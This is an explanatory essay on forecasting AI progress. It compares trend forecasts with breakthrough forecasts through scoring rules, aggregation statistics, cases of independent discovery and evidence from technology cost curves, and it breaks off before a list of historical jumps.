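# Are overall trends in AI capability easier to forecast than individual breakthroughs?

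## What is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasters make dated, checkable predictions about artificial intelligence, such as how capable the best models will be next year, how much computing power will go into them, and which company will release what. Many forecasters think that the overall course of AI is predictable but the particular breakthroughs along the way are not. For example, a forecaster might predict the best score that any model will have reached by the end of next year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of ability maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Another might predict that laboratory X will have a model that solves open problem Y by June. Most people would rather bet on the ECI prediction. But the two predictions differ in three ways, and without considering them separately, it is hard to tell what makes the ECI prediction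 the safer bet, if it is one.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark is useful for one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. A composite score such as the ECI combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so that old and new models can be compared. The frontier is the best result that any model has reached by a given date. Compute is short for computing power, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

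### Three differences

The ECI combines many skills into one score, while solving problem Y takes one or a few of them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering. A forecaster could have picked the overall leader correctly and still been wrong about which model was the better programmer.

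The ECI prediction also names a quantity, while the prediction about problem Y will come out true or false. This difference is mostly one of wording. Any quantity can be turned into a yes-or-no question by picking a threshold. In April 2026, the prediction site Manifold's market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* had separate prices for ranges such as 165–170 and 170–175. A trend can also be used to forecast either the value on a given date or the date when a given value will be reached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked for both kinds of forecast about METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were similar, at 3.4 hours from AI experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (people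 with top records in forecasting tournaments) and 3 from the public. Asked when the figure would reach eight hours, the same groups said 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively.

The ECI prediction can also be correct without identifying which laboratory will set the record. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) from September 2024 to June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one.

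These differences combine freely, as a few variations on the opening pair make plain.

| Prediction | Total or part | Quantity or event | Whose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score on 31 December | Total | Quantity | Anyone's |
| Best ECI score above 170 on 31 December | Total | Event | Anyone's |
| Laboratory X's best ECI score on 31 December | Total | Quantity | X's |
| Best FrontierMath score on 31 December | Part | Quantity | Anyone's |
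| Some model solves problem Y by June | Part | Event | Anyone's |
| Laboratory X's model solves problem Y by June | Part | Event | X's |

The popular claim compares the top row with the bottom one. If forecasts like those in the top row turn out better, the reason might be that totals are steady, that a numerical forecast can be nearly right, or that forecasters didn't have to guess the winner. We can distinguish these explanations only by comparing neighbouring rows.

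### Scoring a quantity

The commonest score for a quantity is the percentage error, the gap between forecast and outcome as a share of the outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* supplies an example. It analyses a survey in which AI Digest, the publisher of a monthly newsletter, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. One question concerned the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year:

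- Median forecast $16 billion, outcome $30.4 billion.
- Error = (30.4 − 16) / 30.4 = 47%.

A careful forecaster gives a range as well, and then one can count how often the outcome falls inside it. This is interval coverage. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence that January. For the revenue of the same three companies in December 2026 she gave a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion, so she thought it 60% likely that the truth would lie between. One such range can hardly be right or wrong. Ten can:

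- Ten ranges, each stated at 60%: about six should contain the outcome.
- If nine do, the ranges were too wide; if three do, they were too narrow.

When the outcome is close to zero, even a small miss can produce a very large percentage error, a problem Hyndman and Koehler (2006) document in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They missed by 1.4 percentage points, but the percentage error was 220%, several times the error on revenue.

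Percentage error makes no sense for the ECI. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, and it calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves"; only differences between scores carry information. Cotra forecast a best score of 169 for the end of 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If that is still the record on 31 December, her error would be 3%. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same forecast would be 7% off. Measured by growth from her starting point of 154, the error would be 25%, because she expected a gain of 15 points and the actual gain would be 20.

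### Scoring an event

The standard measure for forecasts of events is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and about a 20% chance that an AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

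- 80% on the olympiad problem, which AI solved: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- 20% on the paper: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it did not happen, (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it did.

The second line has two answers because the outcome was ambiguous, as Cotra found when she reviewed her forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* in August 2026. By then, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told her that the agents could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She thought the prediction was "beaten in spirit". The score differs by a factor of sixteen depending on which answer is used.

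Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and reports a probability of q, her expected score is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.8. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper.

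The lowest value, though, is 0.16 rather than zero, because the best score anyone can expect on an event of probability p is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.02 for an event with a 2% chance. A Brier score therefore depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an automated forecasting system, market prices score 0.0965 on one set of questions and 0.1106 on a harder set. Whether a question names a particular laboratory also affects the score. If three laboratories each had an independent 40% chance of solving problem Y by June, the best expected score on any one of them would be 0.24. The chance that at least one succeeds would be 78%, so a forecaster with the same knowledge could expect a score of 0.17 on that question.

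Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a world in which a great catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening (say, per year). Forecasters who always predict "no change" will have the better record until the catastrophe comes, and even then their Brier score will be only slightly worse. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, a forecaster who correctly said 2% each year would have a total penalty of 0.98, compared with 1.00 for one who said 0%.

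### Why the two scores do not compare

A 47% error on revenue can't be compared directly with a Brier score of 0.04 on the olympiad, because they measure error in different units. The revenue error is a percentage of a quantity and has no upper limit, while the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so it can't exceed 1.

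The continuous ranked probability score grades a whole probability distribution over a quantity. Gneiting describes it as the integral of the Brier scores at every possible threshold, so forecasting a quantity amounts to answering a yes-or-no question at each threshold. Manifold prices imply a chance of roughly 73% that the year's best ECI score will be at least 170, 45% that it will be at least 175 and 8% that it will be at least 185. If the year ends at 174, those forecasts get Brier scores of 0.07, 0.20 and 0.006. The same trend can therefore be made to look easy or hard to forecast by the choice of threshold.

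However, the integrated score does not make the two forecasts fully comparable. It is in the units of the quantity being forecast, here ECI points, and there is no way to convert ECI points into a score for a forecast about problem Y.

### Two measures that do

One remedy is to measure how much a forecast improves on a baseline, a simple rule that takes no insight to apply. Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the baseline's error. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that does no better than the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. The units cancel in the ratio, so skill can be calculated from Brier scores as well as from errors in revenue forecasts. If one in ten events happens, forecasting 10% every time gives an average Brier score of 0.09, and a forecaster who averages 0.06 has a skill of one third. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*,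 argued that a method should be compared with reasonable alternatives in the situations where people will use it. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) still criticizes studies that offer a plot of forecasts against outcomes as proof, without a simple benchmark.

A forecast's skill score depends on the baseline it is compared with. Cotra's forecast of the ECI record missed by 5 points. A forecast of "no change" would have left the record at 154 and missed by 20, so her skill against that baseline is 75%. But she also reported that the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Extending that trend gives 169.5, which misses by 4.5, so her skill against the trend is slightly below zero. She was sensible to more or less read off the trend, but her forecast's accuracy came from the trend.

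The other remedy is to convert errors into time, by measuring how many months earlier or later than forecast something happened. The frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a point is worth a little under a month. A line at that slope through Cotra's forecast of 169 would have reached 174 in about May 2027. Fable 5.2 reached it on 9 November 2026, six months early. For the revenue forecast, the survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, and they forecast $16 billion a year later. Growth continuing at that rate would have reached $30.4 billion about six months after revenue actually did. Measured in time, the 3% error in the ECI forecast and the 47% error in the revenue forecast are therefore about the same size.

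Forecast error can also be measured in months for events, provided the forecaster gives a date, such as the one by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Comparing forecasts can even reveal some error before the event. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021 and 2037 a year later. These estimates are 12 years apart, so at least one was wrong by six years or more, whatever the true date.

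It would be unfair to compare those six years with Cotra's six months, because she was forecasting one year ahead and Metaculus nearly thirty, and errors in months are comparable only when forecasts look equally far ahead. Converting a miss from points to months also depends on the slope of the trend. At the 6 points a year that Epoch finds for models without the reasoning feature, a 5-point miss equals ten months instead of four, and on a flat trend it has no equivalent in months. The scores themselves are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, the record-holder in June 2026, extends about three points either side of the estimate, or nearly three months of progress.

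### The claim in three versions

With these measures in hand, "trends are easier to forecast than breakthroughs" can mean any of the following:

1. Forecasts of aggregate trends miss by fewer months than forecasts of single events made equally far ahead.
2. Forecasts of aggregate trends beat a simple baseline by a wider margin.
3. Forecasts of aggregate trends are more useful to someone with a decision to make.

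Small errors do not imply skill, because a quantity that hardly moves, or moves steadily, is easy to forecast. Sempere mentions a study in which experts forecast "slow-motion variables" in world politics 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07, which he calls not terrible. But a person who answered "no" to every question would get the same score if 7% of the events happened, so we can't judge the experts' skill without a baseline. The same applies to every accurate forecast of a smooth AI trend. Conversely, a forecaster who is often wrong about breakthroughs may still do far better than the base rate.

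Neither guarantees that a forecast is useful. Sempere complains that AI forecasting questions seldom bear on any decision, and one of his examples asks how many papers on language processing will appear online by 2030. A forecast is useful for a decision if a different answer would change what somebody does, and if it comes early enough to allow for the lead time, the time it takes to prepare. A forecast can meet both conditions and still score poorly. The median respondent in AI Digest's survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did raise it, so the forecast earns a Brier score of 0.49, worse than a forecast of 50% would have earned. But for an official who needs a year to prepare for models that can help a novice make such a weapon, a 30% chance was ample reason to start.

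## Why a total can be steadier than its parts

If a total moves more steadily than its parts, a forecast of the total will tend to miss by fewer months than a forecast of one part. Whether it does move more steadily depends on how the parts combine, because that affects how much good and bad luck cancel out. The AI industry's revenue is a sum over companies, a composite score is roughly an average over benchmarks, and the frontier depends only on the best laboratory.

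### Averaging

Suppose that n laboratories have equal revenue, and that each one's growth next year will differ from the forecast by a random amount with standard deviation σ, which is roughly the size of a typical miss. If the misses are independent, some will be high and others low, and they partly cancel. The standard deviation of the total's growth is then

σ / √n

With four laboratories, the uncertainty is half what it is with one, and with a hundred it is a tenth. The same arithmetic applies to a composite score, where a model's bad luck on one benchmark offsets its good luck on another.

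Misses with a common cause do not cancel. If ρ is the correlation between any two laboratories' misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the variance of the total's growth, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't, so the variance never falls below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.5, four laboratories leave 79% of a single laboratory's uncertainty and a hundred still leave 71%. Even a correlation of 0.03 doubles the uncertainty for a hundred laboratories, from 10% to 20%.

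AI laboratories read the same research, hire one another's staff, buy similar chips and raise money from investors with similar hopes. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, progress sped up at several of them. A forecaster who misjudges the whole industry's rate of progress makes the same error for every laboratory, and averaging does not reduce it. Respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast a combined figure for three companies, and their median was still only about half the actual figure.

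### A handful of large firms

Real companies are also unequal. If laboratory i has a share wᵢ of the total, and the misses are independent, the standard deviation of the total's growth is

σ √(Σwᵢ²)

If four laboratories have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the squares of those shares add up to 0.30. The square root of that is 0.55, so the total is 55% as volatile as a single laboratory. With four equal shares, it would be 50% as volatile. In such a small industry, the number of laboratories therefore affects the total's volatility much more than the inequality of their shares does.

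*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) showed that the volatility of a large economy depends on how unequal its firms are in size. Economists used to argue that individual firms could not explain booms and recessions because there are too many of them. With a million equal firms, each with a volatility of 12% a year, national output would have a volatility of only 0.012%, whereas the actual figure is around 1%. But firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, and the third-largest is a third. Volatility then falls in proportion to 1/ln N, where N is the number of firms, which is much slower than the 1/√N for equal firms. In Gabaix's simulations, output had a volatility of 1.4% with a million firms of such sizes.

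Gabaix then looked at the 100 largest American firms. Their growth rates were almost uncorrelated (0.02 to 0.07, depending on the measure), so most of the variation was specific to each firm. Weighted by size, these firm-specific movements accounted for about a third of the variation in US growth. But large firms may also grow because the economy does, so his main method was to subtract the average growth of large firms from each firm's growth. He explains the reasoning with an imaginary economy in which one firm produces half of all output and a million small firms produce the rest. If output grows by 3%, the big firm by 6% and the small ones hardly at all, a general boom of 3% is a poor explanation, because nearly all the small firms would have had to be unlucky in the same year. He calls the evidence tentative, because the method fails if the largest firms respond to general conditions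 in some way that their size and industry do not capture.

Shocks to large firms matter more in smaller economies. Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000, and di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that such shocks help explain why small economies are more volatile than large ones.

The AI industry is concentrated in a few firms, more like Finland's economy than that of the United States. Gabaix divides each firm's sales by GDP, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. He gets 5.3% for the US in 2008 and 22% for the average country. The equivalent figure for the four laboratories above is 55%. The largest of them would account for just over half of the variance in the total (0.16 out of 0.30), and the top two for more than four fifths, so a forecast of the industry's revenue is mostly a forecast of one or two companies. If the leader's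 revenue came in 50% above expectations, the total would be 20% above forecast even if every other company's revenue matched its forecast exactly.

Growth alone does not make a total steadier. Gabaix points out that if Walmart doubled its number of supermarkets, it would not become steadier in percentage terms, because the new supermarkets would do well or badly along with the old ones. Likewise, a laboratory that doubles its computing power but uses it all on one flagship model has not diversified.

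Trouble at one supplier can affect many firms at once. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* finds that shocks to individual sectors cause sizeable swings in the whole economy only if some sectors are much more important than others as suppliers, directly or through chains of customers. Advanced chips come from very few factories. A single fire at one of them could not be predicted from any trend in AI computing power, but it could delay every laboratory waiting for chips.

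### Several laboratories with the same goal

Averaging applies to quantities. For events, there is safety in numbers of another kind, because a forecast that somebody will solve problem Y survives the failure of all the laboratories but one. If n laboratories each have an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of making a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The date of the first success is also easier to predict than the date of any one laboratory's. Suppose each laboratory's chance is 30% per year, however long it has already been working. The expected wait for a particular laboratory is then 2.8 years, with a standard deviation of the same length. For the first success among the five, the expected wait and standard deviation are both about seven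 months.

As with averages, the gain depends on independence. Suppose all five laboratories rely on the same untested idea, which has a 30% chance of being right, and any of them could make it work if it is. The chance that at least one succeeds is then still 30%. Most real cases probably lie between this and full independence. If the idea has a 60% chance of being right, and each laboratory has an independent 50% chance of making a right idea work, each laboratory's chance of success is still 30%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 58%. Adding more laboratories could not raise it above 60%.

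Whether any of several laboratories will succeed can be harder to forecast than whether a particular one will. If five laboratories each have an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%, so predicting failure is safer for a single laboratory than for the whole group. A forecaster who knows these odds can expect a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.05 on a named laboratory and 0.18 on whether anyone will succeed.

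Historians and sociologists have long collected cases in which several people made the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of such cases, 148 of them by the count in the Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that only the ones made a single time need a special explanation.

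But Merton (1963) also pointed out a flaw in the evidence in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. We usually know who made a discovery but not how many others were working on the same problem and failed. In the formula, we know neither n nor p. He warned that if funders cut the number of teams on a problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", a discovery that had seemed inevitable might not be made for a long time.

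A list of coincidences also can't show how common they are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to count them:

- A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that other researchers got there first on about 2.5% of projects.
- In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they work out, independent teams overlapped on 2.9% of proteins.
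- Among US patent applications, the figure is about 0.02%.

Clancy calculates that even with a 2–3% chance of rediscovery each year, a result that its discoverer had abandoned would more likely than not still be missing after twenty years. This can be reconciled with Ogburn and Thomas because famous problems attract far more people. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, argue that the projects with the highest scientific potential draw the most entrants. In their data, according to Clancy, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year instead, the chance that the result is still missing after twenty years falls to 12%. So far more people can replace the discoverer when everyone can see in advance that a goal matters than when its importance becomes clear only afterwards. The American mathematician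 Persi Diaconis spent 20 years asking colleagues about a problem that had stumped him, and found help only when the Cold War ended and he could ask a Soviet mathematician.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a well-known goal in AI. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level with 35 points out of 42, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). In July 2026, two Chinese companies got perfect scores. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) reported Huawei's as a world first and included a statement from the olympiad's president confirming the 42 points. A day later, Chen reported that Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, was the first. An investor then gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said they all got 42, according to InternetUA's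 *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Someone who predicted that an AI would get a perfect score in 2026 would have been right, since six systems reportedly did, but wrong if they also expected one of the 2025 leaders to announce it first.

These cases are good evidence that laboratories can stand in for one another, but they give little reason to think the laboratories are independent. In 2025 both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. If six laboratories had each had an independent 30% chance of a perfect score in 2026, the chance of all six getting one would have been 0.07%. Either a perfect score had become nearly certain for each of them, or whatever made it possible for one made it possible for the rest. In both cases a forecaster would have needed to know when the shared methods would become good enough,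 which can't be worked out from the number of laboratories.

DeepSeek's R1 is a different case, although people often mention it alongside these, because an earlier model had already shown that the approach could work. OpenAI previewed that model, o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well in mathematics and programming, and described its method. Such a quick follower makes it safer to predict that several companies will soon have an ability once one has it, but helps much less in predicting when the first will get there.

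### The frontier as a maximum

If x₁ to xₙ are the best scores of the n laboratories, then

frontier = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A laboratory that is behind can waste a year on a failed training run without affecting the frontier, so the frontier looks smoother than a typical laboratory's record. But the frontier is a maximum, and adding laboratories does not steady a maximum in the same way as an average. The table gives the standard deviation of the average and of the maximum for n equally good laboratories with independent luck, as a percentage of a single laboratory's. The last column uses an exponential distribution instead of a bell curve, which makes large positive surprises more common.

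| Laboratories | Average | Maximum, bell curve | Maximum, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 119% |
| 10 | 32% | 59% | 124% |
| 100 | 10% | 43% | 128% |

Adding laboratories raises the expected frontier whether big surprises are rare or fairly common, but it makes the frontier steadier only if they are rare. If they are fairly common, more laboratories mean more chances of one, and the frontier becomes less steady than a single laboratory's results.

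The frontier also responds differently to the leader's successes and failures. Suppose the leader is about to release a model that is ten points better than its last. If the release succeeds, the frontier rises by all ten points, while an average over four equal laboratories rises by 2.5. If it fails, the loss is limited by how close the runner-up is. GPT-6 Astra's lead on the ECI, for example, was worth less than two months of progress, so without Astra the frontier would have been less than two months behind. A close runner-up therefore protects a forecast of the frontier against the leader's failures but not its successes, which is a reason to expect that a forecast that is wrong by a lot will be too low.

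Most of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data came from OpenAI, so the recent frontier largely reflects one company's releases. It was steady mainly because those releases were frequent. The 13 records came over 21 months, about one every seven weeks, and at 14 points a year the average step would be about two points. If OpenAI had released one model a year, the trend could have had the same slope, but a forecast for any particular date could easily have been ten points off.

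### Steady inputs and self-fulfilling trends

All of this concerns luck around a trend. Something must also keep the trend going, and in AI the usual candidate is the growth of inputs, above all computing power. Suppose that a score S rises by a fixed amount b each time training compute C grows tenfold:

S = a + b log₁₀ C

If compute grows by the same factor every year, the score will rise in a straight line. The logarithm also makes the score insensitive to large disturbances in compute. If compute normally quadruples each year and a laboratory ends up with 30% less than it planned, it is only about three months behind schedule. The line stays straight only while compute keeps growing by the same factor and b stays the same. A new training method can change b, and data on past spending can't show when someone will invent one.

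Inputs may grow steadily partly because people expect them to. The best-known example is the semiconductor industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s the industry published a roadmap with targets for each coming generation of chips and the technical problems to be solved. Companies that make the machines for printing circuits have to start work years before chipmakers need them. From the roadmap, they knew what to aim for and when their customers would be ready. Chipmakers had to assume that their competitors would meet the targets, so those falling behind had good reason to spend more.

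A simple model shows how much this can help a forecaster. Let x be the distance between the technology and its target, and let each year bring a new random disturbance of standard deviation σ. If nobody reacts, the disturbances pile up, and after ten years the typical distance is √10 × σ, or 3.2σ. If firms close half of the remaining gap each year, then

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5 xₜ + new disturbance

and the typical distance settles at σ/√(1 − 0.5²), or 1.15σ, however far ahead one looks. A long-range forecast of this trend would do well because firms were working to make it come true, not because the forecaster understood the technology.

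AI has no official roadmap like the chip industry's, but it has a looser version, since laboratories and their backers order chips and build data centres years in advance, partly because of trends they have all seen. Whether this keeps progress close to the trend is less clear than it was for chips. A laboratory that falls behind has a reason to spend more, but one that gets ahead has no reason to slow down, so the correction is only upward. It also depends on extra spending still producing extra progress. The chip industry gave up its international roadmap in 2016, when shrinking transistors further had become very expensive and few companies could still afford it.

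The same expectations can also make a trend less stable. If investors come to doubt that progress will continue, they will spend less, progress will slow, and their doubts will seem justified. Likewise, a laboratory whose models speed up its own research can turn a small lead into a larger one. In the model above, that would mean replacing 0.5 with a number greater than 1, so every disturbance would grow from year to year instead of fading.

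## How well trends in other technologies have been forecast

Researchers have tested trend forecasts most thoroughly on the cost of manufactured goods, for which there are decades of annual figures on products as different as transistors and beer. Two rules dominate this work. One is a general form of Moore's law, under which the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = A e^(−mt)

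Here t is time in years, and the forecaster estimates the constants A and m from past data. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed the other rule in 1936, for aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units made so far, doubles:

cost = B x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production. McDonald and Schrattenholzer (2002), in *Learning curves and technology assessment*, call that percentage the learning rate. If w is 0.32, for example, the learning rate is 20%.

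Under Moore's law, costs fall with time alone, so nobody can speed up the decline, while under Wright's law they fall with experience. If production doubles every three years and the learning rate is 20%, cost falls by about 7% a year and both rules give the same forecast. If production started doubling every two years instead, a forecaster using Wright's law would expect cost to fall by 11% a year, while one using Moore's law would still expect 7%.

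### Six formulas compared

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two rules against four others. In one, cost depends on annual rather than cumulative production, so only economies of scale matter. Another is Wright's law with a one-year lag, and the remaining two are combinations. The data covered 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of figures for each. The researchers backtested each formula by fitting it to the data up to a past year, forecasting the years that followed, and comparing the forecasts with the actual figures. They repeated this from every possible starting year.

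Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The economies-of-scale formula was worse at short horizons, and Moore's law was somewhat worse at long ones. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

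Even this narrow win overstates how well Wright's law would forecast costs in practice. The law gives the cost at a given level of production. A backtest can use the actual production figures, but a real forecaster would have to predict them.

The economist Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two rules might forecast about equally well. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law makes cost fall at a constant rate of w × g a year, which is Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, got a similar result with 51 products and technologies. When one rule forecast too high, the other nearly always did too, and by a similar amount. It is therefore unclear from the data whether time or effort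 drives progress, because effort has hardly ever stopped growing. The same ambiguity affects any AI trend that has run alongside steadily growing investment, and it would matter a good deal if that investment slowed.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large an error a forecaster should expect. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

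yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (negative if cost is falling), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 10% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%, whereas a forecast from a straight line fitted to the data would have the cost return to the line. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value of y plus τ times its average yearly change over the last m years.

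Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, and together they have a variance of K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m noisy years, which gives the estimate a variance of K²/m, and any mistake in it counts τ times over. Adding the two gives

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose that yearly shocks are about 10% (K = 0.1), and that the forecaster has ten years of data (m = 10) and is looking five years ahead (τ = 5):

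- Variance = 0.01 × (5 + 25/10) = 0.075.
- Typical error = √0.075 = 0.27 in logarithms, or a factor of about 1.3.

The actual cost would therefore be between the forecast divided by 1.3 and the forecast multiplied by 1.3 about two times in three. Uncertainty about the drift accounts for a third of the variance in the forecast error. It would account for half if the forecast looked ten years ahead, which is as long as the period the data cover.

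Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead with only six years of data behind each one. Because some technologies are far more volatile than others, they divided each error by the technology's own recent volatility and then pooled the results. Errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The likely reason is that shocks are not independent, and a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock, a fraction θ, carry over into the next. The variance becomes

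K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

When θ is zero, this reduces to the simple formula. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons, and it raises the typical error in the example from 27% to 36%. The table gives typical errors at other horizons, also for K = 0.1 and m = 10. Each error is the factor by which the actual cost would differ from the forecast.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
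|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| 20 | 2.17 | 2.82 |

Farmer and Lafond set θ to 0.63 in this correction because that value reproduced the forecast errors they had observed. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, they got about 0.25, which is too low to explain those errors. The larger value may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as lasting changes in the rate of progress. Still, a single value for all 53 technologies was enough to predict how unreliable the forecasts would be, and few forecasting methods have error bars tested so widely.

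Whether errors of this size are small depends on the measure. If cost falls by about 10% a year, a forecast of "no change" would typically be off by 0.55 in logarithms after five years. The trend forecast would typically be off by 0.27, about half as much, which gives it a skill of 50% against that baseline. But an error of 0.27 is equivalent to 2.7 years of progress, or 3.6 years using the corrected figure, on a forecast only five years ahead.

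Forecasts for fast-improving technologies are no more accurate in percentage terms. Farmer and Lafond found that the size of yearly shocks (K) rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, but its yearly shocks were also very large (K = 0.83). With ten years of data, the simple formula's five-year forecasts are typically off by nearly a factor of ten. Because the cost fell so fast, that error is again equivalent to about 2.7 years of progress.

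Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, brings together a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking and sets out a research agenda. The institute is extending the work to AI, with a programme on how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve. Its researchers have also moved from forecasting costs to forecasting adoption. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, forecast that solar power will supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, roughly all the useful energy the world uses today, with a 90% range of 18 to 290. Despite this wide range, they conclude that even the most aggressive official scenarios are too pessimistic about solar.

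### Sudden jumps

If progress follows a random walk with modest shocks, an invention should rarely achieve a century of progress at once. Katja Grace and her colleagues looked for such inventions in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). They measured a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. For example, if a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year, and someone reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

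Grace and her colleagues examined 38 trends, and 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' progress. Twelve had a jump equal to at least a century's progress that was also a clear break with the earlier trend, and ten events accounted for all of these jumps. The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than to an estimate for technology in general. On average, the clear, century-sized jumps contributed 14% of a trend's total progress.

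Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events, and they have little in common:

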